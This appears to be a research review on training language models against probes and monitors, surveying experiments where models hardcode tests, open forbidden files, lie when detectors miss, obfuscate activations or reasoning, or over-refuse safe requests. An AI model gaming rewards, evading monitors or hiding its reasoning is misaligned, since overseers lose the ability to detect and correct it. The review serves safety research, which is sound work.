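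The improved judge undid only part of the loophole's damage. The reference text supported 11% of the claims in the models' biographies without a monitor, 32% with the improved judge, and 49% when the reward had no loophole.

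## When does training against a probe produce honesty, and when concealment?

Training against a probe tends to produce honesty when an honest answer is easy to find and earns as much reward as a dishonest answer that the probe misses. When undetected dishonesty earns more, the outcome depends on how much the probe misses, how heavy the penalty is and how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Probes can also lose accuracy during training even when the reward doesn't depend on them, so a probe that stops firing is not proof of concealment.

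### Three outcomes in a coding task

Taufeeque and colleagues studied these conditions in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. A 2026 literature review, *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, compares their results with those of similar experiments. *The Obfuscation Atlas* uses a task called MBPP-Honeypot, in which a model writes a Python function and can see the test case that will score it. The model can solve the general problem or hardcode the expected answer. A length penalty in the reward makes hardcoding the highest-reward option, and a second penalty, based on a deception probe, counters that incentive.

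The trained models fall into three groups. Honest models write real solutions. Models with an "obfuscated policy" write deceptive text that the probe misses even when it is run on the original model's activations for that text. Models with "obfuscated activations" write deceptive text that the probe detects from the original model's activations but no longer detects from their own.

Two settings influence which outcome is likely. One is the weight of the probe penalty, and the other is $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the KL penalty. Since the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, a concealed hack with reward $R_c$ becomes more common than an honest answer with reward $R_h$ when

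$$R_c-R_h>\beta\log\frac{p_h}{p_c},$$

where $p_h$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities of the two answers under the original model. Suppose the hack earns 1 more than the honest answer, but the original model writes it only once for every 10,000 honest answers. With $\beta=0.1$, hacks end up as 69% of the answers. With $\beta=0.2$, they are 1.5%.

A heavier probe penalty lowers $R_c$ only for hacks that still raise the probe's score. A heavier KL penalty also lowers $R_c$ for hacks that the probe misses completely, provided the original model would rarely have written them. In the Atlas experiments, the original model rarely produced either the hardcoded answers or the text that concealed them.

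Raising the two penalties made honest outcomes substantially more likely in all four models that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. When the penalties were strong enough, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to hack, so honesty did not reduce their ability. But models with an obfuscated policy often finished training with lower probe scores than honest models, so researchers can't use the probe score from training to tell the two apart.

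Refitting the probe during training hardly changed how often each outcome occurred. Refitting had mattered much more in Libon and colleagues' experiments, where the gradient ran through the probe.

### Probes that fail without a penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models on the task without any probe penalty. The models learned to hardcode, and probes trained on deception in other settings became poor at detecting it, with AUC falling from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding a probe penalty did not make this drop larger.

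A fresh probe trained on this task still detected hardcoding from the activations with an AUC of 1.00. The general probes failed even when the researchers fitted them to the trained model's activations, so outdated probes don't fully explain the failure. The model's representation of hardcoding seems to have moved away from what its representations of other kinds of deception have in common.

The models also became more likely to call hardcoding acceptable, doing so in 10–40% of their responses to questions about it before training and 45–65% afterwards. The review takes these results to mean that the models came to represent hardcoding as honest. Whatever the explanation, the control matters for every experiment in which a probe fails after penalized training, because the probe might have partly failed without the penalty.

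### Lie detectors in preference training

Drift can't help a model conceal anything if the probe never reads that model during training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used their lie detector only to label training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a system prompt that supplies some facts, a user question about them, and two prewritten answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. The detector was a logistic regression on a middle layer of the original model, which was Llama-3.1-8B in most experiments. They trained it on 5% of the examples and ran it on the rest.

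Cundy and Gleave gave a truthful answer a value of 1, a lie that the detector missed a value of 2, and a lie that it caught a value of −1. These values represent human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector catches it. Simulated raters choosing between the two answers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave trained some models on these choices with DPO. For others, they first trained a reward model to predict the choices, then used GRPO to maximize its score.

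The GRPO model lied in 8% of its answers with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% with one that caught 57%. Lying rose abruptly under GRPO, and most models lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. Under DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

Lies chosen at random would not have paid at these catch rates. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a random lie earns on average

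$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t,$$

which is more than the truth earns only when $t$ is below one third. At $t=0.57$ it earns 0.29. The GRPO model must therefore have concentrated on the lies that the detector misses, and the detector from training did indeed miss nearly all of them.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO can reinforce whichever of several new answers the reward model scores highest. DPO has only one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes lies the detector misses from lies it catches, so it mostly learns how often the raters prefer lies in general. With the same detector, a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying under GRPO, which is consistent with this explanation.

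The KL penalty had the effect the inequality predicts. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased, but when $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, $\beta$ mattered much less, probably because the reward model had too few successful lies to learn from.

The concealment was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained against the weaker detector scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

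Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, and a strong pull towards a model known to be honest. It is unclear how well this advice applies to the largest models. They found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but expect larger models to need fewer successful lies to learn to evade the detector. They also note that developers of reasoning models are weakening the pull by using ever smaller values of $\beta$. In addition, the models they started with had already been trained to be honest.

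### Scoring on a frozen copy

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses probes to reward a model for dealing with its own errors. One probe picks out each claim in Gemma-3-12B-IT's long factual answers, and another estimates whether the model made it up. When a claim looks invented, the model chooses in a separate exchange whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. Goodfire trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could check claims on the web.

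During training, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's internal representations can't raise the reward on their own. The trained model could still learn to write text that hides the concept from the probes. Goodfire tried to prevent this by keeping the probes simple and multiplying their scores by ratings of whether the response was legible and on topic.

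The main result was a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but much of it came from the system around the model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in ordinary answers | 10 |
| Retractions and corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

The 58% reduction also relies on sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Only the first row measures a change in the model's tendency to hallucinate without intervention. That change is modest, but it does not come from saying less, since the original and trained models both made about 63 checkable claims per answer.

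The probes remained useful after training. On the trained model's activations, the monitoring probes caught 56–61% of hallucinations, and 85–88% of their flags were correct. The original validation test gave an AUC of 0.94, but under easier conditions, so comparing the results can't establish whether accuracy fell. The monitoring probes were never used to supply the reward. In one run, the probes that did supply it picked equally successful responses whether they were applied to the original model's activations or the trained model's. Goodfire concludes that learning the desired behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but accepts that further training might change this.

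The frozen copy may not be what protected the probes. Fel and colleagues compared several ways of scoring in a number puzzle, where Qwen3.5-9B had to reach a target number but was given only a range containing it. The exact target was in a file, and the prompt included an instruction not to open it. The model could also earn full reward honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

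Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score from the reward almost eliminated such attempts and raised honest solutions to 96–98%. This worked whether the score came from the model in training or from a frozen one, and also when the gradient flowed through the score. On a fixed set of attempts, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when the gradient flowed through the score, but stayed at 87–90% when it didn't, whether or not the scorer was frozen. A refitted probe reached 97–98% in every case.

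The honest behaviour carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, where they were forbidden to open a file containing the solution. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of attempts, and the models trained with an internal score opened it in at most 0.4%. Models trained with the frozen scorer solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48–60% for those scored on their own activations. But the frozen scorer was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so its size may explain the difference.

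The text can still change in unwanted ways when the scorer is frozen. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues based the reward entirely on a frozen model's harmfulness score. Harmful answers became rare, but the trained models also refused 14–20% of safe requests that resembled harmful ones. With much longer training, they produced long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the scorer rated as harmless.

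### Evasion or changed belief?

In the Atlas experiments, a reward penalty added nothing to the drift in activations. This seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' conclusion that such a penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its representations to evade a probe.

A member of the Atlas team argues in a forum comment that both experiments show the same thing, and that neither shows a model learning to fool its probe. On this account, RL makes hacking answers common, and further training on those answers changes what the model regards as deceptive. The probe's score falls because the model no longer represents hacking as deception. The commenter tested this on models from the coding task, using a fixed set of hacks and a quiz about whether it is acceptable to override an evaluation:

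| Model | Change in deception probe's score | Quiz answers endorsing the override, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6 |
| RL without a probe penalty | −0.17 | 10 |
| RL with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned on answers from the penalized models | −0.27 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned on hacks the original model wrote when prompted | −0.13 | 10 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the changed-belief account, because neither model was trained against a probe. Fine-tuning on the penalized models' answers reproduced all of their drift. This could overstate the effect of the answers' content, since a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when the text doesn't show them, which Fel and colleagues call subliminal learning. Fine-tuning on the original model's own hacks avoids this problem, and it produced about half the drift.

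The figures are less clear on whether the penalty adds anything. The unpenalized model's drift of −0.17 lies inside Wong and colleagues' 95% interval for penalized runs (−0.37 to −0.12). A difference of four answers on a quiz of twenty could easily be chance. The quiz also measures what a model says about hacking, which training on hacks could change without causing the probe's failure.

Two of Wong and colleagues' observations point towards evasion. The first is that drift was concentrated around the monitored layer. The commenter replies that this layer had the clearest deception signal to begin with, so a real change of belief would show most strongly there, and also reports a large shift at layer 27, which nobody monitored. The second observation, which is harder to answer, is that the probe trained on hacks from the coding task drifted on new seeds even though it had suppressed hacking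 there. Those models had few successful hacks to learn from, so training on hacks doesn't easily explain the drift.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. A penalty influences which hacking answers survive, and the commenter found that the hacks in the penalized runs were less blatant than those in the other runs. Training on these subtler hacks may change the representation more than training on blatant ones would. If so, the penalty would cause additional drift, as Wong and colleagues say, but it would do so through the text, which is all it can directly put pressure on according to the policy-gradient argument.

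The reason a probe fails makes no difference to someone relying on it, as the commenter acknowledges, but it does matter for choosing a new one. If the model has only shifted its representation away from one direction, refitting the same kind of probe should help. If the model no longer treats hacking as deception, a better deception probe will keep missing the hacks, but a probe for hacking itself can still find them, as the Atlas control showed. A model that considers hacking acceptable may also be more inclined to do it, so the changed belief is not evidence of a weaker disposition to hack.

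### Does a well-paid honest answer explain the differences?

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* suggests that much depends on whether honest behaviour is easy to find. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed, so no honest answer earned a high reward. The models learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so training had changed the activations as well as the wording. In Goodfire's experiment, by contrast, a model could earn the reward by stating what it knew and admitting what it didn't.

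*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives a general reason to expect this. If breaking the penalty is the only way to do well, the penalty has to be very robust. If a desirable alternative exists, breaking the penalty only has to be harder than switching to that alternative. The experiments mostly fit:

| Experiment | Can the model do well honestly? | What undetected dishonesty earns | Result |
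|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle (Fel and colleagues) | Yes, once it finds the pattern | The same | Honest solutions |
| Hallucinations (Goodfire) | Yes, by admitting errors | The same | Fewer hallucinations |
| Hardcoding (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | More, because of the length penalty | Depends on the two penalties |
| Lying (Cundy and Gleave) | Yes, always | Twice as much | Depends on detector, $\beta$ and algorithm |
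| Hard coding problems (Wong and colleagues) | On about 20% of problems at first | The same as a correct solution | Mostly hacking with the first probe |
| Harmful answers (Gupta and Jenner) | No | The only high reward | Evasion |

Training can produce dishonesty even when an honest answer is available. Without a penalty, Fel and colleagues' model opened the forbidden file every time, although the honest route earned the same reward. In Cundy and Gleave's task, telling the truth required no skill, yet a model trained with a weak detector lied in 93% of its answers. The outcome depends more on the difference in reward between honesty and undetected dishonesty, and on how rarely the original model would have given the dishonest answer, as in the inequality above.

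The experiments in the table also differ in their models, probes and length of training, any of which could contribute to the pattern. Wong and colleagues provide the most direct test because they varied problem difficulty within one set-up. Easier problems led to less hacking, with or without a monitor.

The availability of honest solutions explains what the models write better than it explains drift. Honest solutions were available in the Atlas task, yet the deception probes failed even without a penalty. The review leaves open whether a penalty adds to drift when honest solutions are much harder to find. The closest case is Wong and colleagues' hard problems, where drift was larger with the penalty than without it, but by too little to settle the question.

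## Should the tools used to inspect a model also be used to train it?

Inspection tools can also be used for training, but only if developers keep a separate check out of training that is unlikely to have the same blind spots. Once a detector has been used to penalize a model during training, the fact that it finds nothing is weak evidence that the training worked. Penalizing only outputs is the usual alternative, but it doesn't reliably preserve developers' ability to inspect the model either.

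### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2025 passage in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on the final output and never on the method that produced it, because studying the method is how they find out that a model is misbehaving.

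Yudkowsky's list also contains the main reason for wanting to break this rule. He argues that loss functions act on observable behaviour, and that a misaligned system could produce the same behaviour to fool people. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* starts from the same worry and concludes that training should reward something about the internal process. It accepts Yudkowsky's objection but replies that some methods may sacrifice far less interpretability than others for the same reduction in misbehaviour.

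In the comments, the essayist ranks four approaches from worst to best: letting the gradient run through a probe, adding the probe's score to the reward, computing that score on a frozen copy of the model, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. Fel and colleagues' number puzzle supports ranking the gradient approach worst, but not ranking a frozen copy above the model's own activations.

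### How much is an untouched test worth?

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes an argument by Matt MacDermott, who illustrates it with an example. Suppose 90% of a lab's ideas for training produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to pass it without becoming aligned. If the lab trains its models to pass the test, only 10% of them are aligned, as before. If it instead discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 remain, so half of the remaining models are aligned.

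The example extends to a lab with two such tests whose errors are independent. If the lab keeps both out of training, about 8 aligned models and 1 misaligned model in 100 pass both, and 90% of the survivors are aligned. If it trains on one test and learns nothing from that test's result, the other gets it only to 50%. In terms of odds, each untouched test contributes a factor of nine:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\cdot\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

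Training on a test therefore gives a better final model only if it multiplies the odds of alignment by more than nine, which here means raising the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50%. MacDermott assumes that training achieves nothing, but the experiments on honesty show that a penalty sometimes changes behaviour a great deal.

Discarding models is also expensive, which gives a lab a strong financial reason to train on its tests. With both tests held out, only 9 models in 100 pass, so the lab must train about 11 to get one it can use. If training on the first test raised the share of aligned models to 50%, half would pass the second test, and the lab would need to train only two.

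The calculation also depends on the tests' errors being independent. If models that learn to fool the first test also fool the second, holding the second back leaves the share of aligned survivors at about 10%.

### Replies to the objection

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models unless beliefs and desires are stored separately, as described earlier, or interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely.

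Byrnes bases that design on human compassion. The belief that a distant friend is suffering can move people, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to something inside the brain's model of the world. But people also learn to avoid triggering such reactions. Byrnes doesn't claim that the design would solve alignment. A commenter suggests using gradient routing to apply interpretability-based updates only to the weights responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether a language model has such weights.

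Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, defends research on training with model internals without endorsing its use. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour. Whether outputs are a safe proxy and internals an unsafe one is an empirical question. Internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than knowing that someone is watching.

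The distinction can be blurry in practice. A commenter on Nanda's essay observes that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on the final layer's activations. Using a separate, fixed reward model resembles scoring on a frozen copy, and developers have trained on such scores for years.

Bronson Schoen replies that developers need a detector that they keep out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and after that the internals. If they train on internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that it is now hidden in the internals. He also expects labs to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

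Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes break, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also questions how much would be lost, since he trusts no existing lie detector and regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety assessments as experimental.

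That last argument has become weaker. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so in its text. The team checked this finding with independent methods.

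Goodfire argues that developers need interpretability during training because models learn many things from a dataset that nobody intended. With it, developers could see what a model would learn from each example and choose which of those lessons to keep. To keep a way of checking the result, the company suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and testing with slower, more powerful ones, such as activation oracles and automated interpretability agents. It calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent the testing tools can be from the training tools.

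### A rule that applies to any measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that developers must keep some test of what the model is really thinking, and must not train on that test or on anything "remotely similar" to it. This rule applies whether the test measures the model's internals or its outputs. He sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning, because good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He considers written reasoning the best candidate for the held-out test, but would prefer to have several such tests.

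*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favorable to using such measures in training. It suggests that if the measures are diverse enough, a model may find it harder to fool all of them than to behave well. It describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. Reasoning helped the model when it faced only a monitor of the code or only a monitor of the reasoning, but not when it had to get past both.

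This supports using varied monitors, but it doesn't remove the need for Kokotajlo's rule. The researchers could measure success because they had asked for the flaws. A lab training an ordinary model wouldn't know which flaws to look for, so it would need a separate measure to tell whether the combined monitors had worked.

### Do output penalties leave inspection intact?

Mowshowitz's rule assumes that a model trained on its outputs can still be inspected by other means. The clearest test is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning could continue reward hacking without making it obvious in that reasoning, which counts against training on reasoning, as Mowshowitz would expect. But Drori and colleagues (2025) found that training on outputs alone can also make reasoning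 less informative, because the same model writes both.

Neither result shows that the damage is inevitable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who notes that Baker and colleagues' monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, which may have made concealment easier than solving the task honestly. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann and colleagues summarize a general method for predicting the damage. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning.

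Reasoning is predicted to become harder to monitor if the two parts of the reward conflict, easier if they support each other, and neither if they are unrelated. Experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability, and also found that models have difficulty optimizing such rewards. In one task, a model had to keep track of coin flips while a length penalty pushed it to abbreviate, and readers could no longer tell exactly what it was reasoning about.

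*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a badly specified reward can do similar harm even when nobody penalizes the reasoning. Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, without using a monitor's verdicts or labels of bad behaviour. This training restored some of the monitoring signal in all three kinds of setting, including in models that had learned to evade a monitor. In two of them, the model's outputs also became more correct or more honest. The repaired reasoning therefore comes from a model that behaves differently, and it can't serve as a neutral record of what the earlier model was doing.

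Output training can also make existing probes less useful, as it did with the general deception probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' runs without a probe penalty. A newly trained probe still worked in those runs, so the model could still be inspected.

### What can developers hold back?

A developer who trains a model against one probe can hold back others that read different layers or were fitted to different data, and can fit new probes afterwards. These other probes often still work, judging by the results from distant layers in Wong and colleagues' experiments and from refitted probes in Fel and colleagues' number puzzle.

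Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe repeatedly during training. A frozen probe trains the model against one direction, whereas a refitted probe trains it against representing the concept in any readable form. He expects refitting to make the penalty more effective but also to break more interpretability tools. Libon and colleagues found that the behaviour changed only when they refitted the probe, so the most effective penalty may also break the most tools.

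Judges offer less variety because they all read the same text. If the text no longer shows the misbehaviour, switching judges won't help, and held-out judges did lose accuracy in Wong and colleagues' runs. Similarly, developers who train on a probe should reserve other kinds of tools as well as other probes, since all probes read the same activations.

Keeping a measure out of training also requires care throughout a company. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can influence properties they meant to leave alone, which makes their evaluations misleading. Training on scenarios that resemble a later test is also risky, because the model may learn to recognize tests.

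Developers can also act on what a detector finds without penalizing the model for it. One commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests monitoring an internal measure of reward hacking during training and stopping when it rises. The developers would then find the tasks the model has learned to exploit, fix them, and resume from a point before the hacking began. No reward depends on the detector, so training never rewards the model for evading it. Hacks the detector misses could still spread, but only because the tasks reward them.

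### What large developers have said

In public statements from the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly discuss model internals as something to monitor. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company has tried to maintain a rule of not supervising its models' reasoning. It hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect that reasoning from supervision. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on the reasoning less and less. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which blurs the boundary the rule depends on. They are also becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning and more capable without writing it down. OpenAI is therefore working on monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

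Google DeepMind's safety team is preparing for the same loss. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue that written reasoning should remain informative on tasks a model can't solve without it. But they also see research on internals as preparation for models whose reasoning people can't monitor. The company already uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes monitoring activations more urgent.

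Commercial interest is growing too. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The talks don't necessarily mean that OpenAI plans to train on a model's internals, because Goodfire also builds monitors, such as the probes in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that detect reward hacking in real time.

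The decline of written reasoning strengthens both sides of the debate. If more misbehaviour leaves no trace in the text, output penalties will miss more of it, so there is more reason to train on internals. But developers would then also have to rely mainly on internals to check the model, so training on them without holding some back for inspection would risk more than it did when Mowshowitz wrote his rule.

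## How could one test whether a disposition was removed or moved?

No single test can establish whether a disposition was removed or moved, so researchers need several tests with different weaknesses. They also need to run each test on a model that never had the disposition, because most tests give a nonzero reading even when there is nothing to find.

Researchers have rarely checked such tests on models whose internal state they knew. Kaleem (2026) did this for factual knowledge in *Compared to What?*, teaching two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of invented people and then trying to make them forget 48 of these people. One comparison model had never learned about the 48. For another, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so those layers still encoded the facts no matter how rarely the model gave the answers. A test has to distinguish these two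 models before it can show that unlearning removed the facts.

Behavioural tests could hardly distinguish the two cases, with an AUROC of 0.51–0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes, relearning and the logit lens (which converts an intermediate activation into a next-token prediction) did better, with AUROCs of 0.65–1.00. These models are tiny and a fact is simpler than a disposition, but the same check would be worth running before trusting a test for dispositions.

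### Behaviour on new inputs

Testing the model on prompts unlike those used in training can reveal whether the disposition moved to other inputs. Matched pairs of prompts work well for this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. When they asked the model how to make a quick buck, none of its answers were misaligned. When they added "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. The rate was also zero when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The prompts in each pair differ in little except the reference to fishing or the sea, so that reference probably caused the misaligned answers.

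This test only works if someone thinks of the right cue. An automated search helps but misses a lot, so if it finds nothing, the disposition may well still be there. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent access to models with hidden behaviours and allowed it ten guesses at each. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

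An unlearned model can also show less of a behaviour than a model that never learned it. Kaleem's never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while two models unlearned with NPO gave it −33 and −36. A model that never learned where someone was born would not be expected to rank the true city far below the others. Every unlearned model Kaleem tested showed this gap. Some of the drop was general damage, since the probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about. The gap also shows only that training pushed the answer down, not how easily the answer would return.

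### Held-out and retrained probes

If the probe used in training stops detecting a concept but held-out probes still detect it, the network has probably changed along one direction and kept the concept elsewhere. If the held-out probes fail too, retraining a probe shows whether the concept can still be read linearly in some other form.

As with toxicity, a high score may only mean that the model can recognise the behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers, yet retrained probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, about the same as before training. This is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether the disposition to give harmful answers was removed.

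*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that probes could still distinguish two contrasting kinds of prompt with 93–99% accuracy after unlearning. A capable model would probably represent that difference whatever its inclinations, because the difference is in the prompts themselves. A more relevant probe would predict what the model is about to do. The researchers tried to predict which questions the original model would give in on, but their probe was barely better than chance, so they could not use it to check whether the inclination survived unlearning.

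Retrained probes can also learn something other than the intended concept. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary use reached nearly 100% accuracy by relying on the format of the prompts. The remedy was to include both formats in both classes. Using the same fixed set of answers for every model would also avoid the ambiguity of the toxicity experiments.

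Low probe scores aren't conclusive either. Kaleem's probes found no more of the forgotten facts in models unlearned with NPO or RMU than in the never-taught model, but the unlearned models still relearned those facts faster. The difference was clear for RMU and small for NPO. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) similarly reports that suppressed answers remained almost fully recoverable while the suppressed features stayed inactive.

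### The same text in both models

A probe's score can fall because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. Running both models on identical text separates the two. Let $s_0(y)$ be the probe's score when the original model processes text $y$, and $s_1(y)$ its score when the trained model does. If $y_0$ and $y_1$ are answers written by the original and the trained model, the total change in the average score is

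$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_0(y_1)]-\mathbb{E}[s_0(y_0)]}_{\text{changed wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_1(y_1)]-\mathbb{E}[s_0(y_1)]}_{\text{representation drift}} .$$

Suppose the average score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, but the new answers score 0.5 under the original model. The change in wording then accounts for 0.3 of the fall and drift for 0.4. Drift measured on the old answers could be different, so it is best to report both figures.

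Drift alone doesn't show whether a model has lost a concept, moved it or come to represent the behaviour as acceptable, because all three can lower scores on the same text. Training without a penalty can cause drift too, so the experiment needs an unpenalized model for comparison. Drift can also vary by layer. In the study of deceptive behaviour, the average projection at layer 56 of one model moved from +176 to −171, while the direction at layer 8 hardly changed.

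### Adding the direction back

Researchers can add the concept's direction to the trained model's activations and see whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the later layers can still produce the behaviour, though the model may never activate this direction by itself.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how misleading such interventions can be. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) restates its toy example, in which a network writes a value $x$ into an activation as $(x,0,x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The second coordinate is always zero, so the value reaches the output only through the third. If we change the activation along $(1,1,0)$, copying over the component it would have if $x$ were larger by 1, we add $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and the output rises by exactly 1. We seem to have found where the network stores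 $x$, but the intervention leaves the third coordinate unchanged and works by activating a pathway that the network doesn't use.

This can happen in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites one direction from the earlier study that lowered a measure of the model's preference by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activation raised it by 8%. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole layer is a warning sign, but not proof of an illusion, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. For a penalized disposition, the safest approach is to choose the direction before training, then add the same amount of it to the penalized model and to a model that never had the disposition. If both models then misbehave equally, the test gives no evidence that anything remains from before the penalty.

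Deleting a direction has a similar weakness. When Libon and colleagues deleted the refusal directions from their trained models, harmfulness scores rose by at most 0.07, whereas the same procedure raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. But the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and more often reinterpreted them or wrote disrupted text. Their behaviour therefore didn't depend on refusal, and the disposition to help with harmful requests could have survived elsewhere.

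### Relearning speed

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) compared relearning with first-time learning in chess. Some models never received a training signal for replies to check. Others were taught the skill, which was then removed either by withdrawing that signal or by unlearning. Starting from the same probability of a legal reply, the never-taught models needed 5–20 times as many tokens to reach the target level as the models that were relearning. In models of web text, where removal had been less complete, the factor was 0.8–2.7.

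The test would have been misleading without the never-taught models. These models learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens a fresh network needed, or 3–8% counting some warm-up steps, because they had already learned most of it from the rest of chess. Fast relearning can therefore reflect general ability, so the comparison model must be equally capable. Marosi and Antal also tried teaching a scrambled version of the rule, which took 2.4–16 times as many tokens as the true one, showing that the models were not just quick to learn any rule.

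The result also depends on the retraining data. Chess models unlearned by gradient ascent largely recovered within 12 steps of training that gave no signal on replies to check, while models never taught the skill hardly changed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a suppressed secret returned after one step of training on the secret but not after 50 steps on unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained models on text with sentence structure similar to the forgotten material. Models that had been trained to decline questions recovered almost everything within a few steps, while those that had been trained with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less.

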